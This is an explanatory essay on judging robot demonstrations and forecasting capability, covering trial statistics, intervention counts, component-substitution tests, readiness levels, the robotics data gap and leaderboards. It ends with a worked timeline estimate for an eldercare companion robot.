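Repeated trials show how often the robot fails. If its chance of failing each trial is *p*, it will succeed *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* successes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

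*GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist's report on its April 2026 model, describes runs in which a robot folded 86 T-shirts, folded 200 boxes and packed 1,800 blocks without human intervention. If every attempt succeeded, the T-shirt run shows only that the robot fails less than about once in 29 attempts, and the block run suggests that it fails less than once in 600.

This reasoning works only if the company decided in advance which run to report. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 42% chance of folding 86 shirts in a row, so it could probably produce such a video within a few attempts. It would almost never pack 1,800 blocks in a row, so that result is impressive even if the company chose its best run.

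An average can also hide the worst case. A robot that always succeeds in nine homes but only 90% of the time in a tenth has an average success rate of 99%. Testers should publish the result for each home and each person, and repeat the same request several times, as Humanity's First Exam did with its questions.

### Counting interventions

Success rates also depend on how much help the robot had. In *SAPS* (2026), people could correct a robot while a VLA controlled it. Together they succeeded significantly more often than the VLA alone, and the people had to do less than if they had controlled the robot throughout. A company that published only the combined success rate would overstate how well its software works alone.

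An intervention rate should include how often a person stepped in, for how long and why. The acceptable rate depends on the job. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps out. That failure rate is acceptable for sorting parcels but not for supporting a person.

Records of interventions also miss mistakes nobody noticed. If a robot keeps talking after the woman has stopped listening, it won't call for help and its log will show a successful conversation. To find such errors, someone has to review a random sample of recordings, with the permission of everyone in them.

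### Replacing one component at a time

When a robot fails at the whole task, a substitution test can show which component is responsible. A hidden person takes over one component at a time while the software does the rest. The component whose replacement improves performance most is the main limit on the robot.

For example, a robot might hear a request correctly 90% of the time, choose the right response 60% of the time and carry it out properly 80% of the time. If it needs all three and the errors are independent, it succeeds 43% of the time. For simplicity, this example assumes that a person would do each part perfectly.

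| Part the hidden person takes over | Success of the whole |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Hearing | 48% |
| Carrying out the response | 54% |
| Choosing the response | 72% |

The engineers should work on how the robot chooses its response, because spending a year perfecting the microphones would raise success by only five percentage points.

When several components are weak, it is better to start with people doing every component's job, then replace them with software one at a time. If all three components worked 30% of the time, the robot would succeed in about 3% of trials, and replacing one component with a person would raise this only to 9%. If people were doing all three jobs, replacing one of them with software would cut success from 100% to 30%, which is much easier to detect.

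Wizard of Oz studies were originally meant to measure this distance piece by piece, according to Thill (2026) in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*. A hidden person stood in for the hardest part of an unfinished system, and developers used the recorded interactions to replace that person bit by bit. Each new piece of code was supposed to keep the system performing at least as well overall, and the work was finished only when code had replaced the person completely.

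*Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017) describes a study of human-robot dialogue that suits this method. One hidden person handled the conversation and another drove the robot, because a single person had struggled to do both in pilot trials. Researchers can therefore automate the conversation while a person keeps driving, and see what gets worse.

Thill argues that researchers in human-robot interaction have largely lost sight of this purpose. Many studies use a hidden operator to simulate abilities that no robot has and test how people react, but nobody then builds those abilities. *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) includes an earlier complaint that researchers tend to "wizard away" the hardest problems.

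A hidden person is not always a perfect replacement, because even a person can find it hard to time replies through an operator's interface. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) examines how that interface shapes the interaction. Participants' beliefs matter too. In *It's only a computer*, researchers separately varied whether a person controlled a virtual interviewer and whether participants thought so, because people may disclose more to a machine. Anyone running a substitution test should therefore tell all participants the same thing about who is in control.

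Researchers can also replace one piece of software and keep the rest fixed. *VIA* (2026) compares five general AI models that controlled a robot arm through the same controller and the same five basic commands. On six simple tasks, such as opening a drawer, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7% of trials, Claude Fable 5 in 23% and GPT-6 Astra in 93%. The choice of model had therefore been the main limit on these tasks.

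### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often rate how mature a technology is using technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s. The European Union uses a version in its research funding. The table applies the scale to a robot that steadies people.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Researchers know the principles and have an idea for using them | A design for arms that yield under load |
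| 3–4 | The main parts work in a laboratory | An arm supports a weighted dummy |
| 5–6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | The robot steadies volunteers in a mock bedroom |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | It steadies older people in a few homes |
| 8–9 | The finished system passes its tests, then proves itself in use | Families rely on it for months |

A readiness level applies only to a particular use. A humanoid could be at level 9 as a theme-park entertainer and at level 3 as a carer. A robot also can't be more ready than its least ready essential part, so averaging the levels of its parts would be misleading.

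The scale doesn't show how long the next level will take. Jibo got far up the scale by reaching customers' homes, but its makers still went out of business. A technology can also stay at level 4 for decades if nobody pays for the next step.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Forecasters can also compare the data a robot has with the data it may need. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

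The estimate makes three assumptions:

- Robots need as much experience as language models, measured in human viewing time.
- Only recordings that combine video with the robot's motor commands count.
- Nobody speeds up the collection.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't expect the third assumption to hold. He considers simulation too inaccurate for handling objects and online video too imprecise, so he recommends using traditional engineering to put robots to work on narrow jobs, where they can collect data. Ambi, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but the figures show that it can work.

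The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a more hopeful estimate. It calculates that a single robot would need 70,000 years to collect 2 trillion useful tokens (units of data), roughly what the language model Llama 2 was trained on. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for videos of people, which leaves 0.7 years. The post says that the savings may not multiply like this. If simulation and video both show a robot what a cup looks like but not how hard to grip it, the robot still has to learn grip from real contact.

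Companies have since collected data much faster than Goldberg's rate. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), Generalist announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had half a million hours. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings, then on a smaller set that included 7,200 hours from robots in real homes.

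In November 2026, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human motion data from a collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The full collection, about 114 years, is only 0.1% of Goldberg's total of 100,000 years, but more than 100 times the largest set he had cited 15 months earlier. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that training sets for language models have doubled about every six months. If NVIDIA's collection grew that fast, it would reach Goldberg's total in about five years.

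Much of this new data wouldn't meet Goldberg's second assumption, because it records people, not robots. O'Shei points out that video of human hands doesn't capture joint forces or touch. Still, NVIDIA reports that increasing its human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled its robots' average task completion. Generalist trained its base model without robot data and then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Both results come from the companies themselves, but they suggest that the second assumption is too strict.

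Simulation has improved too. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA announcement, describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables.

Some roboticists doubt that data is the main problem. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a debate on the question in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL summarises it in *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that only experience can prepare robots for messy surroundings. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without mathematical models, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't".

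The evidence since then favours Rus and Tedrake on tidying a kitchen. Kaelbling's warning matters more for a robot that holds someone up, because engineers need to know the robot's limits before it reaches them. The new data also helps less with that kind of robot, because a million hours of hands moving objects may include very few moments when a frail person loses her balance and grabs someone's arm.

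### What robot leaderboards measure

Leaderboards rank robot models on a shared set of tests. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three of them, RoboLab-120, RoboArena and MolmoSpaces, and finds that the first two mostly test picking things up and putting them down.

| Leaderboard | Where the tests take place | What the robots do |
|---|---|---|
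| RoboLab-120 | Simulation | 120 household tasks |
| RoboArena | Real laboratories, where volunteers compare two models at a time | Tasks for a single arm |
| MolmoSpaces | Simulation | A wider range of tasks, some for robots that move around |
| RoboDojo | Simulation and real worktables | 42 simulated and 18 real tasks |

The post concludes that no model clearly leads on all three. It also reports that some teams that volunteered to assess models on RoboArena often left some of their assigned evaluations unfinished. Simulated tests are easier to control, and *RoboLab* (2026) found that its simulated results correlate with real-world results.

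RoboDojo gives the most detailed comparison with people. Its simulated tests cover five abilities, and three expert operators provided the human baseline.

| Ability | Best model | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes and objects | 9% | 88% |
| Precision | 12% | 64% |
| Long tasks | 15% | 74% |
| Memory | 12% | 74% |
| Following open-ended instructions | 2% | 80% |

Memory and instructions matter most for a companion, and the best model did worst of all on instructions. These results are from 3 July 2026, and the leaderboard covers only robot models, so they don't show what a general model like GPT-6 Astra could do with the same arms.

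The tasks involve objects, not people. In one of the tasks closest to social interaction, the robot watches another robot arm put things in a basket and then has to repeat the sequence. No task requires the robot to hand a cup to someone with shaky hands or to notice that the person has changed their mind.

Thill reports that user studies are by far the largest category of submissions to the main conference on human-robot interaction, but many use scripted robots. Those studies measure how people respond to things robots can't yet do, while household-task leaderboards measure what robots can do without people. A combined leaderboard could run the same household tasks with a person in the room who interrupts, gets in the way and sometimes wants to do the job themselves.

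### Questions to ask of a demonstration

Most people will see a video of a robot long before they see a test result. These questions help to judge one:

- Did a person control any part of the robot, and for how long?
- How many attempts did the company make, and how did it choose this one?
- Had the robot trained in this room, or with these objects or people?
- Is the video uncut and at normal speed?
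- What counted as success, and who judged it?
- How well would a person do with the same robot?
- Did anyone do something the company hadn't planned?
- When the robot made a mistake, did it notice before someone told it?

### A worked estimate: a companion that can help an older person at home

The method can be applied to a robot companion that talks with an older person, fetches things, notices trouble and steadies them when they stand up. This goal is more modest than interacting as another person would.

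For this estimate, the robot has to pass a 90-day trial in the homes of 20 older people who have never met it. Independent judges must rate its behaviour in sampled incidents about as good as a trained care worker's. A remote operator may step in no more than once a week per home, and the robot must not cause any falls.

Even a trial with no falls would leave some doubt about safety. If each person stood up with the robot's help ten times a day, the trial would include 18,000 attempts. The risk of a fall on each attempt would then probably be below one in 6,000, but each user could still fall once every 600 days.

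The readiness levels in the next table are rough judgments about use in an older person's home.

| Component | Evidence so far | Trend | Readiness | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The best systems usually reply on time, but still interrupt pauses | Very fast | 7–8 | Tests with hesitant or tearful speakers |
| Noticing trouble | Models from 2025 missed most social mistakes and never noticed an absent user | Vision is improving quickly, but newer models lack a comparable social test | 4 | A current model matching people on the Jibo videos |
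| Memory over months | Good recall within a conversation, but many invented answers about things the user never said | Improving, with few long tests | 4–5 | A 90-day study that counts false memories |
| Fetching and tidying | Figure's robots completed 56% of chore trials in 30 unfamiliar homes | Fast | 5–6 | An independent test with people at home |
| Steadying a person | No reliable demonstration | Unclear | 2–3 | A robot that safely supports volunteers who stumble |

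The next table gives the assumed median number of years until each component is good enough for the trial. The central figure for chores is close to the Metaculus forecast of 2032 for a reliable household robot. The figure for steadying is shorter than the Metaculus forecast of 2041 for changing a nappy would imply, because AI may speed up the research. The fast column halves each central figure and the slow column doubles it.

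| | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Noticing trouble | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Memory over months | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Fetching and tidying | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Steadying a person | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Combining the parts and running the trial | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| **Median date without steadying** | **2032** | **2038** | **2049** |
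| **Median date with all components** | **2035** | **2044** | **2061** |

The dates come from the same kind of calculation as the earlier six-problem one, but each component has its own median. In the central case, the chance that all five components are ready reaches 50% after about 14 years. Combining them and running the trial adds three more years.

The estimate is therefore 2035 to 2061 for the full robot, and 2032 to 2049 for one that can do everything except steady a person. These ranges only show how much the answer depends on the assumptions, and the true date could fall outside them. The calculation again treats the components as independent, although one advance in AI could improve conversation, noticing and memory together.

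Such an advance might not bring the robot much closer. Halving the times for those three components makes the central date only about one year earlier, because the physical skills would still take longer. Halving only the time for steadying makes it about three and a half years earlier.
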